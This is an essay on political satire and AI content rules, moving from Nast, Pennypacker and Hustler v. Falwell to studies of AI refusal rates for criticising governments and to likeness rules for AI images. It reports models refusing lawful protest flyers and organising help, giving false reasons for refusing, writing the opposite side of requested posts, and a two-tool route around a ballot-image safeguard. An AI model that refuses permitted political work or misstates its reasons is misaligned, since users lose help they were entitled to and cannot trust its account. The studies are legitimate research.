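William Tweed, who ran the Democratic machine in New York City, had no law he could use against Thomas Nast, whose cartoons in *Harper's Weekly* showed him as a bloated thief. Tweed is supposed to have said that he didn't care what the papers wrote, because "my constituents can't read, but damn it they can see pictures". His theory was much the same as Persil's, without the constitutional argument. By Nast's own account, an intermediary offered him up to $500,000 to study art in Europe, and he refused. Many of Tweed's allies lost their seats in November 1871, but the *New York Times* had printed the city's fraudulent accounts that summer, so nobody can say how much Nast contributed to the defeat. The episode does show that a rich official can fail to buy off a satirist who has a secure publisher.

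During Pennsylvania's 1902 campaign for governor, the cartoonist Charles Nelan drew the Republican candidate, Samuel Pennypacker, as a parrot. Pennypacker won, and in January 1903 an ally in the legislature, Frederick Pusey, introduced a bill against cartoons that ridiculed a person by depicting them as a beast, bird, fish, insect or other animal. The bill protected and bound everyone, but it was widely understood to be about the parrot cartoons. Walt McDougall, who worked for the same Philadelphia paper as Nelan, responded by drawing politicians as vegetables and household objects, with Pennypacker as a beer mug and Pusey as a small potato.

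The bill failed, but that May Pennypacker signed a broader libel law that let people sue newspapers for careless reporting and made papers print the names of their owners and editors. Cartoonists went on drawing him, and the legislature repealed the law in 1907. An inventive artist can easily get around a rule that bans one device, and in this case the workaround was funnier than the original joke. The libel law was potentially more dangerous because cartoonists could not avoid it by drawing a politician as a different species, and it would have most hurt papers that could not afford a lawsuit.

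*Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) concerned a general rule, found in many states, that anyone who deliberately causes severe distress by outrageous conduct may have to pay damages. *Hustler* had run a mock advertisement in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell described drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. The jury found no libel, because nobody could take the advertisement for fact, but awarded Falwell $200,000 for emotional distress.

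The Supreme Court reversed the award without dissent. Chief Justice William Rehnquist recalled Nast's campaign against Tweed and said that political cartoons often work by wounding their subjects. He thought a test of "outrageousness" would let jurors punish speech they merely disliked. Public figures would therefore have to show that a parody made a false statement of fact and that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

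The resulting rule deliberately treats targets differently, so a private person may still be able to recover damages for cruelty that a senator has to put up with. Midjourney's 2024 block on pictures of Biden and Trump did the opposite, giving the two most powerful targets the most protection. *Hustler* was a national magazine with expensive lawyers, so the case is weak evidence of how an ordinary citizen would have fared against Falwell, but anyone can rely on the exception the Court made.

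### Apple and the cartoonist

In December 2009 Apple rejected an iPhone app by the animator Mark Fiore, whose political cartoons ran on the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s website. Apple's developer agreement let it refuse anything it judged objectionable, such as obscene or defamatory material, and the company told Fiore his app broke this rule by ridiculing public figures. The rule applied to every developer, but it covered most of what a political cartoonist does.

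Fiore did not contest Apple's rejection of his app. In April 2010 he won the Pulitzer Prize for editorial cartooning, and a journalist reported the rejection. Within days Apple asked him to resubmit the app, and it approved it that month. Fiore asked what would happen to someone with a better app and no Pulitzer.

Apple responded in September by publishing guidelines that exempted "professional political satirists and humorists" from its ban on offensive or mean-spirited commentary. The exemption resolved the embarrassing case but left amateurs under the ban. In trying to be fair to satire, Apple had given an advantage to a speaker with an established reputation, in this case one outside government.

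### How far the comparison with AI holds

The French law of 1835 is a poor guide to what AI refusals do, because a censor forbids publication however the picture was made, while a model's refusal withholds only one tool. The user can still draw the picture by hand and post it the same evening. Nobody goes to prison when a model refuses a request, so citing Daumier's imprisonment in an argument about image generators is an exaggeration.

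The licensing of printers is a closer precedent. French printers could lose their licence over a customer's picture, so a cautious printer had good reason to turn down a risky job. How much that hurt the customer depended on whether another printer in town would take it, just as the effect of an AI model's refusal depends on whether another model will accept the request. Stamp duties and deposits are also closer than censorship, because they raised the cost of speaking without banning any opinion. Their history supports the third premise of the argument, that poorer speakers replace less. But the burdens differ in size, since Cobbett's readers faced a tripled price every week and a refusal may take two minutes of a user's time.

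The earlier rules also differed from a uniform AI rule in whom they bound. The French interior ministry granted permission for caricatures and did not need it itself, and the British Treasury received the revenue from its own stamp duty. Those rules therefore favoured the state by design. A uniform AI rule binds the ministry too, so it can favour the state only through resources the state has besides the model, such as money like Pitt's £200.

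Censorship of caricature fell hardest on people who could draw, but an AI model's refusal barely affects them. It mainly affects people who have an idea for a picture and can't draw it well. Philipon was nearly one of these people. Thackeray called him "an indifferent artist", and he worked mostly by suggesting subjects to Daumier and other artists and writing their captions. He could do that because he owned the newspapers and paid the artists. Someone with the same talent and no money might now describe the picture to a model, and would then depend on what the model would draw.

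## How often do AI models refuse to criticise or mock a government?

Calculating how much a content rule limits a speaker requires a refusal rate, the r in the formula for what each speaker keeps. The best measurement so far comes from the Oversight Board's July 2026 study, which also supplied the 34% in the worked example. Like the other tests in this section, it covers text. Pictures of politicians fall under separate rules.

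### Ten models and ten governments

In March 2026 the Board's researchers sent seven requests to ten models from six companies. Two requests were for political criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three were for yes-or-no opinions on whether the target had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The last two were for an argument that violence against the target was justified and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

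The targets came from ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey have laws that punish criticism of the authorities and actively enforce them. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either have no such laws or hardly ever use them. The Board calls the first group restrictive and the second permissive. In each place the researchers named four targets: a high office, the person holding it, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. They repeated every request five times, which should have produced 14,000 answers, but 476 were lost to technical faults. Software sorted the remaining 13,524 into refusals and compliance, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

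On average, the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about permissive places and 34% of those about restrictive ones. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between AI models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places. The confidence interval was wide, from 2.75 to 27.1, and the comparison covered only ten places.

The other requests showed no such gap. The models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and they refused violent content 94% of the time for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones. If merely mentioning Saudi Arabia made models more likely to refuse, they should also have declined more often to give opinions about it. The extra refusals appeared only when the user wanted critical material to use or pass on.

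All the requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, where it is legal to criticise any of these governments. The Board gives the example of people in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia and get less help than they would with another target. The study doesn't show what a user in Bangkok would get, or what anyone would get from a consumer chatbot, since the researchers reached the models through developer services. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust and made one of the ten models. The Board says Meta had no role in the research.

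### The average hides most of the variation

Few people use ten models, so the average describes hardly anyone's experience. The spread for flyers and limericks was very wide:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
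| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board's "Claude Sonnet 4" is version 4.5, and its "Claude Opus 4" is version 4.1. Claude Opus 4 was stricter still about permissive places, refusing 47.5% of requests about Chile, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. For a critic of a restrictive government, then, r could range from zero to 59% or more, depending on which model she used. Two models from the same company can also differ greatly, as Google's did.

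GPT-5.2 comes closest to a uniform rule, since it refused about a quarter of the requests whichever group they concerned. Most of the other models treated governments unequally. The study doesn't show how much citizens would still lose if companies made refusal rates equal, because a company could do that by refusing either more or fewer requests. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, would treat all governments equally if it refused 16% of requests about each one, or 59%. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast treated targets equally by refusing none of these requests.

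Refusing to criticise and refusing to give an opinion seem to be separate behaviours. Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer and limerick but was among the models least likely to say whether a leader had done a good job. The Board thinks developers probably trained models to withhold such opinions to avoid accusations of bias.

### Taiwan, Turkey and policies that may not exist

Some replies included direct references to foreign law. Criminal penalties or lèse-majesté came up in Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning in almost all its refusals about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. This may suggest, but does not establish, that the models have learned restrictive countries' laws and now apply them everywhere.

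Taiwan is an exception because people there can criticise the government freely, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the restrictive countries. Anthropic's models account for much of this. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5%, compared with 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. Turkey is an exception in the other direction, because Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer the researchers requested against President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. One guess is that models respond to how dangerous or disputed a subject looks in their training text, where Taiwan often appears alongside China's claim to it.

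Models often gave users plainly false reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Saudi Arabia's Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, and in one reply it said it could not criticise him "or any other specific political leader". It also declined every flyer against Xi Jinping and the King of Thailand. But it wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles, four out of five against Gabriel Boric, then president of Chile, and three out of five against Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister of Japan. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five flyers against Xi, in one case telling the user that it did not produce protest flyers, but it produced them against all five leaders of permissive places. Every model except Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash said at least once that it could not target particular leaders, but targeted them in other replies.

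A user who reads that AI models don't write flyers about heads of state may decide not to try another model after the first one refuses. Nobody has measured how often people believe such explanations.

When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments and also more likely to advise against protesting restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick consistently said users should not support restrictive governments, but it often also said there were no good reasons to protest against them. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting a restrictive government, 57% mentioned "risk" in their reasoning, compared with 12% for permissive governments. That advice may be prudent for someone in Riyadh, but the user was in Australia. DeepSeek's answers about China look more like loyalty to the authorities, since its V3 model took their side in all 60 opinions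 it gave about them.

### The same request in Paris and in Chengdu

Countries differ in many ways besides their speech laws, which limits what the Board's comparison can prove. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the request the same and changing only the place.

The study used 216 political requests written in the voice of an ordinary citizen who wants to do something lawful and peaceful. One group of requests, about a pension reform, has versions set in Chengdu and Xi'an, in Paris and Toulouse, and in the invented towns of Ashford and Northgate. Only the cities and the name of the government change. The invented towns are there to check whether naming any place at all makes a model more cautious.

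The researchers tested four Chinese-developed models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four US-developed ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), and two small open-weight models, one from each country. Apart from GPT-4o, the American models are newer than the Board's. These are the shares of English-language requests that each group openly refused:

| Models | About China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place |
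|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-developed | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| US-developed | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers swapped in Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

The results for the Chinese-developed models are the clearest evidence in this literature that a model can treat one government's critics differently from another's, because nothing in the request other than the government could explain the gap. They don't show why the gap exists. American models such as Claude, which no Chinese regulator approves, had a smaller version of the same gap. Chinese regulation is the obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one.

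The zero in the table matters as much as the 86.1%. When a citizen of a democracy asked a recent American model for help with lawful political activity at home, the model never openly refused. That counts against the argument's first premise, that AI rules block political speech citizens want to make, at least for these people and this kind of request. The Board found more refusals for permissive places, including 23% from GPT-5.2, but it used blunter prompts. It mentioned only that there was a protest and asked for a flyer critiquing someone, while Liu and colleagues stressed in their requests that everything would be peaceful and lawful. The newer models may also refuse less, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results differ.

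In a broader comparison, Liu and colleagues tested four Chinese-developed and four American models to see whether the Chinese ones refuse political requests in particular or are just stricter in general. The results were inconclusive. The researchers used 58 pairs of harmful requests, each matching a political one, such as help with rigging elections or censoring the press, with a non-political one of similar severity. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But when the researchers reassigned the country labels among the eight models in every possible way, about 24% of the assignments produced a difference at least that big. With so few models, one or two unusual ones can decide the result, and dropping GPT-4o and Gemini removed the effect altogether.

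### Why organising draws more refusals than complaining

The study's other main finding concerns collective-action potential, the degree to which a message helps people organise rather than just state an opinion. The idea comes from research on Chinese social media by the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, the three reported in 2013 that censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but disproportionately removed posts that could bring people together.

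Protesting is dangerous if few others turn up and much safer in a crowd, so people decide whether to join partly by what they expect others to do. A call to meet in the square on Saturday changes those expectations even if it contains no criticism. A complaint about a corrupt mayor, by contrast, may help the national government learn where its officials are failing.

To test whether models make the same distinction, Liu and colleagues wrote half their requests about organising other people, through protests, petitions, boycotts, sit-ins, strikes or public meetings. The other half asked for help with research or writing that the user would do alone. Chinese-developed models refused 59.7% of the organising requests and 32.6% of the solitary ones. The researchers also varied whether the user supported or opposed the government:

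| Chinese-developed models | Acting alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| In support of the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Against the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

These models refused to help organise a rally for the government more often than they refused to help someone acting alone to criticise it. A censor's worry about crowds would produce that result, whereas a plain bias towards the government would not. Organising was not the main problem by itself, since moving from solitary work to organising raised refusals by only 8 points for apolitical activities, such as a charity book drive for a library.

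The models still did not closely match the censors that King and his colleagues described, because they refused 42% of solitary criticism. They seem able to distinguish such criticism from mobilisation. When the researchers asked the four Chinese-developed models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three did so without refusing, and they correctly labelled 95.2% of solitary political criticism as non-mobilising. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may restrict more than they need to because the penalty for allowing too much is worse, but they can't rule out that the refusals are side effects of safety training or of state media in the training data.

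American models showed the pattern as well, refusing 15.0% of organising requests and 0.5% of solitary ones. They refused almost nothing set outside China, which implies that they refused around 45% of the organising requests set in China. China's rules require a security assessment before release for generative AI services with "the capacity for social mobilization", but that can't easily explain what American models do. The American companies may be concerned for the user's safety. American models would be much less likely to help someone organise a lawful petition in Wuhan than one in Denver.

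The Board's results support the same conclusion. Almost every model that refused anything refused more flyers than limericks, whichever group of countries they concerned. DeepSeek-R1 warned that a flyer about China might "incite discord", and GPT-5 mini resisted writing "persuasive political messaging" about both permissive and restrictive places. This evidence is weaker than the controlled comparison because flyers and limericks differ in seriousness as well as collective-action potential.

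If the pattern is general, models are most likely to refuse the kind of content that people without an organisation need most. A ministry, by contrast, can summon its supporters by memo. A refusal only slows people down, but organising usually has a deadline, so even a short delay does more harm than it would when writing an essay.

### What counting refusals misses

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the Chinese-developed models. The effect of organising was nearly the same, but the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign democracies shrank by 42 points. This was partly because the models more often deflected requests instead of refusing outright. They deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, often by referring the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting deflections as refusals widened the gap again, but it remained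 smaller than in English. The coding of the Chinese answers was still preliminary, so the exact numbers may change.

In an earlier study of Chinese-language answers, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. They took the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. Most of the questions asked for information, not criticism, but a model's refusal to discuss an event also makes it hard to use that model to write a leaflet about it.

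When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No Llama or GPT model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The difference between Chinese and other models was much smaller for 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't be the whole explanation. Models refused less in English, but the language of the question mattered less than where the model came from. Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM, the least restrictive of the Chinese models, came out before China's generative AI rules took effect in August 2023. But they caution that ChatGLM also had academic origins and that their study can't show that regulation caused the refusals.

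Some answers were worse than a refusal because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A reader who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to look further. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China.

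Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University found a milder kind of substitution. For a chapter in the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, they turned 50 headlines from American news sources into 264 questions and had four models argue both sides of each. No model openly refused. But when asked for social media posts answering "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 each answered "yes" 22% of the time, compared with 6% for Grok 4 and 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The software that judged which side a post took was right in 89% of the cases that humans checked, so some of these reversals are probably errors, but errors alone would not explain why GPT-4o's rate was seven times Gemini's.

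### Refusals fell between 2024 and 2025

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues tested eight models in August and September 2025 with 64 prompts on lawful but contentious subjects. Only some of the prompts concerned governments, such as those on whether Jair Bolsonaro threatened Brazilian democracy or whether Taiwan is a sovereign state. Grok 4 fulfilled every request, Llama 4 and Mistral Medium 3.1 fulfilled 95%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fulfilled 91%. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 fulfilled 80%, Claude Sonnet 4 73%, and Alibaba's Qwen3 53%.

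How often the models complied depended heavily on what the user planned to do with the text. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 fulfilled all 24 requests to set out the arguments for a position, but GPT-5 wrote 68% of the requested Facebook posts promoting a position and Claude wrote 58%. A public post isn't necessarily a call to organise, but it is closer to political action than a list of arguments. Only the two Chinese models refused to list arguments, and they did so on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre.

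The same team had tested three of the companies in February 2024. Between the two tests, the share of requests fulfilled rose from 36% to 73% for Anthropic, from 46% to 91% for Google and from 71% to 80% for OpenAI. The 2025 test used more prompts, so the comparison is rough, but differences in wording are unlikely to explain a doubling. The change suggests that companies can reduce refusals quickly when they want to. They can also increase refusals, as happened with GPT-4.1 and text about Israel in August 2025.

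In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on politically sensitive prompts from several countries and concluded that most of them practise some form of censorship. The researchers count a refusal as censorship if the model still refuses after they mask the prompt's political intent, a definition not everyone would accept. SpeechMap, a public test that scores models on political criticism, protest and other controversial subjects, has ranked Mistral AI as the most permissive company, ahead of xAI.

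### Would a ministry get the same answers?

None of these studies compares refusals to citizens with refusals to government users. Liu and colleagues have their users introduce themselves as ordinary citizens, and the Board's prompts don't identify the user. Nobody seems to have sent the same requests as a ministry's press office. The state's r is therefore unknown, even for publicly available models.

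Some indirect evidence exists because governments and their critics tend to ask for different things. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Chinese-developed models refused 65.7% of requests to organise against a government and 53.7% of requests to organise for one. If both sides replaced the same share of what the models refused, the share of output lost would be about 22% larger for critics than for supporters. The difference was larger for the American models, but nearly all of it came from requests about China. They refused roughly two-thirds of requests to organise against the Chinese government and about a quarter of those to organise in its favour, as estimated from the published rates and regression.

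Other results point in the opposite direction. In Greene and Shapiro's tests, the subject with the most reversals was the firing of government workers. When asked to write posts playing down the effects of the executive branch's dismissal of independent agency officials, the models often wrote the critics' version instead. Such reversals would hinder a White House staffer drafting talking points. The harmful requests that Liu and colleagues tested, such as help with suppressing an opposition, would also mostly interest people who hold power or want to seize it, so refusing them protects citizens' expressive power.

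The tests don't show how often ordinary people run into refusals either. Researchers choose contentious requests because models might refuse them, so a 34% refusal rate for flyers and limericks about five restrictive governments doesn't mean that a third of citizens' political requests fail. Someone who wants help with a letter to her MP about a bus route will probably never see a refusal. A researcher would need logs of what people ask for to estimate the overall loss. The companies have those logs, but these studies did not use them.

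An easier, more direct test would be to run the Board's prompts twice on the same models, once with a line identifying the user as a volunteer organiser and once as a government communications office. This would show whether public models refuse officials less often, but it would not cover government customers whose contracts provide a different model.

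## May people make AI pictures of their rulers?

A caricature of a president has to show his face, while a protest flyer can simply name him. Likeness rules therefore matter much more for pictures than for text, and AI companies have changed theirs several times since 2022. They have tried blocking pictures of politicians, letting politicians opt out of being depicted, and requiring their permission first. Besides varying in strictness, these rules affect officials and their critics quite differently.

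### From blocked names to an opt-out form

In 2022 Midjourney, an image generator run by a small San Francisco company, stopped users from making pictures of Xi Jinping. They could still make pictures of Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Techdirt. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023) described Xi as the only world leader the service protected this way. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said he wanted to "minimize drama". He wrote that political satire in China was "pretty not-okay" and would at some point endanger users there.

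In a fuller version of the quotation, given by the blogger Tim Boucher, Holz also said that access for people in China mattered more than other users' ability to make satire. This was a trade-off, since people in China are citizens too and the tool was useful to them. But the block applied everywhere, so a user in California could not use the tool to mock Xi either. Boucher noted that he could still make hundreds of pictures of other politicians, including a young Putin as a pot-smoking hippy.

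Midjourney blocked pictures of Biden and Trump before the 2024 US election. OpenAI went further that year and had ChatGPT refuse to make pictures of any real person. In the month before the vote, the company rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates on the two main parties' tickets, according to Greene et al. (2025).

That figure comes from real users rather than researchers' prompts, so it is some of the best evidence that likeness rules block pictures people want. It doesn't show how many of those users wanted satire, a convincing fake or a joke birthday card, or how many then got the picture from another tool.

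OpenAI dropped the blanket block in March 2025, when it gave ChatGPT a new image generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) said that the model could now draw adult public figures, that anyone who objected could opt out, and that the change might help satirical and political speech. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, wrote that she wanted the rules to apply equally regardless of status and didn't want OpenAI to decide who was "important enough" to count as a public figure. An opt-out list let each person decide whether the model could depict them. American courts, by contrast, have to decide who is a public figure when they apply *Hustler v. Falwell*.

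For video, OpenAI required prior consent through its Sora app, which blocked videos of public figures unless they had created a "character", a stored likeness whose owner controlled who could use it. The dead could not create one, but users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his daughter Bernice King found demeaning. OpenAI then paused the use of his likeness, Fortune (2025) reported. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reported that the company saw "strong free speech interests" in depicting dead public figures but let their estates ask for a block. Heirs could therefore stop users from depicting a political figure decades after his death. OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026, but consent remains part of its general rules.

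### What the companies allow in late 2026

OpenAI's rules depend on how the user makes the picture. Its usage policies require consent only for a likeness that could pass as authentic. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) was stricter about photographs, which users could not edit without the explicit consent of any real person shown. Under that guidance as written, a user could type a request for a picture of the prime minister in clown shoes, provided he hadn't opted out, but could not upload his photograph and add the shoes.

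OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 says that political deepfakes of real people break the rules. It also lists religious satire and "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" among miscellaneous things to guard against. Much satire of politicians is both fabricated and compromising, but the card doesn't explain how the filters distinguish satirical pictures from malicious ones.

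In October 2026 OpenAI added a milder measure. ChatGPT now draws cartoons when users ask for pictures of election interference or pictures that may discourage voting. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says this preserves room for social commentary. It probably does for most jokes, since a cartoon of a minister stuffing a ballot box makes the same point as a photorealistic image and is much less likely to fool anyone.

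Outside tests suggest that OpenAI's rules block fewer images than their wording implies. According to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), the company's new generator produced images spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. In OpenAI's own tests, fewer than 1% of political prompts led to the user seeing a forbidden picture. The results most likely differ because the two organisations used different prompts and different definitions of a forbidden picture.

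Google's written rules are broad. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bans impersonating someone without explicit disclosure in order to deceive, which leaves room for labelled parody. But Google also bans content that facilitates "the insulting of others", and that clause, taken alone, would cover most caricature. Any adult, whether a minister or a student, whose likeness appears in a Gemini picture without their explicit consent can complain to Google if they use a personal account and pass a selfie check.

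In practice Google had become fairly permissive by October 2025. That month the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked six generators to show fifteen politicians and other well-known people at a protest. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that Gemini, until then one of the most restrictive, now made realistic pictures of Biden and Trump. ChatGPT drew about half of the fifteen, including JD Vance and Kamala Harris. Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift, and xAI's Grok refused nobody, though neither produced a good likeness of Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York. Sora showed people only if the user had tagged their character.

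A year later the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, repeated its spring tests of election fakes on six image generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found that only one company had made real safety improvements. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. A Grok response to the researchers included the statement "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities". This is weak evidence of xAI's actual rules, but it is consistent with Grok's output in the Tow Center test. Midjourney's guidelines still prohibit images for political campaigns.

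Someone who wants to mock an American president with an AI picture can therefore very probably get one from a mainstream tool, and a realistic one if they try tools from more than one company. For American targets, this is evidence against the premise that AI rules block political speech citizens want to make. It is weaker evidence about leaders such as Xi, whom these tests did not cover.

### How consent becomes a veto over mockery

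When trains run late, a transport minister's press office might want an AI picture of her opening a new station, while a commuter might want one of her asleep on the tracks.

A total ban treats the press office and the commuter equally, since the model refuses both, but the commuter loses more. Flattering pictures of an official often show something the official can actually do, so the press office can send a photographer to the next station opening. Satire usually needs an invented scene, such as the minister asleep on the tracks, which nobody can photograph. The commuter can still draw the picture by hand, or ask the model for an object everyone will recognise as the minister, much as Charles Philipon used a pear to represent King Louis-Philippe.

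An opt-out allows both pictures by default. If the minister fills in the form, the commuter can no longer use OpenAI's tools to mock her, but her own staff presumably can't use them to make her portrait either, since the form asks OpenAI not to depict her at all. This makes the opt-out less attractive to politicians who like making AI pictures of themselves.

Prior consent removes that cost:

1. The model starts by refusing every picture of the minister, whoever asks.
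2. She gives her own staff permission, and they make the picture of the new station.
3. The commuter asks for permission, and she says no or never replies.
4. If she later lets everyone use her likeness, she can still set conditions on what they do with it.

Sora offered almost exactly these controls. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), owners of a character could revoke access at any time and delete videos of themselves, including other users' unpublished drafts. They could also turn on a stricter setting that limited embarrassing situations. A politician using this setting could have invited the public to make videos of her while excluding most satire.

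This can happen even if the company favours no one. Its rule protects the commuter's face as much as the minister's, but many more people have reasons to mock a minister than to mock a commuter. In effect, the rule allows whichever pictures the person shown approves of. In the formula for what each speaker keeps, the refusal rate falls to zero for the state's pictures of its own leaders and approaches one for pictures that mock them.

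This advantage doesn't depend on the state's money. A rich company or national newspaper could hire artists to replace the blocked picture, but it could not buy permission to make the picture with the restricted tool. Business leaders and film stars have the same veto over pictures of their own faces, but the veto damages public debate most when the person holding it is also in power.

A rule requiring consent for AI likenesses restricts a politician's critics more than the politician, who can consent to his own. During his 2025 campaign for mayor of New York, Andrew Cuomo, by then out of office, released an AI-made advertisement that showed him driving a subway train and washing the windows of a skyscraper. His opponent Zohran Mamdani responded without a picture, suggesting that a fake Cuomo might be better than the real one. A consent rule would have allowed both the advertisement and the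 remark, but Cuomo's opponents would have needed his permission to make an AI picture of him crashing the train.

The veto's importance depends on whether officials use it, and there is little evidence that they do. In April 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) observed that politicians seemed either to have decided against using OpenAI's opt-out or not to know about it. ChatGPT refused to draw about half the people in the Tow Center test, but that could be because of filters rather than opt-outs. The veto also covers less now that Sora is gone, because OpenAI's current consent clause gives the minister little control over an obvious cartoon.

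### What the rules prevent

Likeness rules also protect people whom officials want to humiliate. If the White House had needed Nekima Levy Armstrong's consent for its edited picture of her, she could have refused. A rule that let anyone make fake pictures of anyone else would end ministers' power to veto pictures of themselves, but it would also take that protection away from private critics.

Sexual fakes are the clearest harm. The American Sunlight Project, a research group in Washington, reported in December 2024 that it had found more than 35,000 mentions of sexual fakes depicting 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women. A woman who expects this treatment may decide not to stand for office, or may say less once elected, which is a loss of expressive power that the formula leaves out.

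A company can block sexual deepfakes without blocking politicians' faces in general. When OpenAI began allowing images of public figures in March 2025, it kept what it called heightened safeguards against sexual deepfakes. In its September 2026 tests, the filters stopped 89% of prompts designed to produce sexual images of any kind, and users saw a forbidden image in about 0.5% of cases. The law can be equally narrow. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

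Fabricated statements and scenes before an election are harder to separate from satire. A fake video of a candidate withdrawing from the race can mislead voters before anyone corrects it. Campaigns, notably the Republicans' Senate committee, are already making realistic fakes of opponents, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026).

Likeness rules would not stop many election fakes. The Brennan Center's researchers obtained pictures of an invented person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a fake federal memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive. Because none of these needs a politician's face, rules about forged documents and false voting information would cover them better, and those rules would not restrict the commuter's picture of the sleeping minister.

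Weak safeguards can also be easy to undo. When the researchers asked the image and video generator Runway to show someone tampering with mail ballots, it replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. They uploaded the result to Gemini, which put the ballots back. A forger could do the same, and so could a satirist who noticed the change.

Stricter safeguards block more legitimate requests. In OpenAI's March 2025 tests, testers tried to get around the filters on many subjects, including politics. Adding the chat model's own refusals to the filters cut forbidden results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. On prompts modelled on ordinary use, wrongful refusals stayed below 1%. The extra caution therefore mainly affected requests close to what the rules forbid, as political satire often is.

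### What the law requires of officials and satirists

Company rules apply only to the company's own users, but legislation can cover a picture whichever tool made it. Five jurisdictions have taken different approaches:

| Law | Does it bind officials? | Satire | Who enforces it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | Yes, its wording covers any person or entity | Exempt if labelled | Courts, when candidates, election officials or recipients sue | Struck down in August 2025 |
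| California, AB 2655 | It binds large platforms, not speakers | Exempt | Courts, when candidates, officials or government lawyers sue | Struck down in August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, except for some police uses | Needs only an unobtrusive disclosure | National regulators | Applies since August 2026 |
| South Korea, election law | Yes, it covers everyone | No exemption | Election commission and prosecutors | Took effect in January 2024 |
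| India, IT rules | It binds platforms and AI services | No exemption | IT ministry and courts | Took effect in February 2026 |
| China, labelling measures | No exemption for official accounts | No exemption | Internet regulator and other agencies | Took effect in September 2025 |

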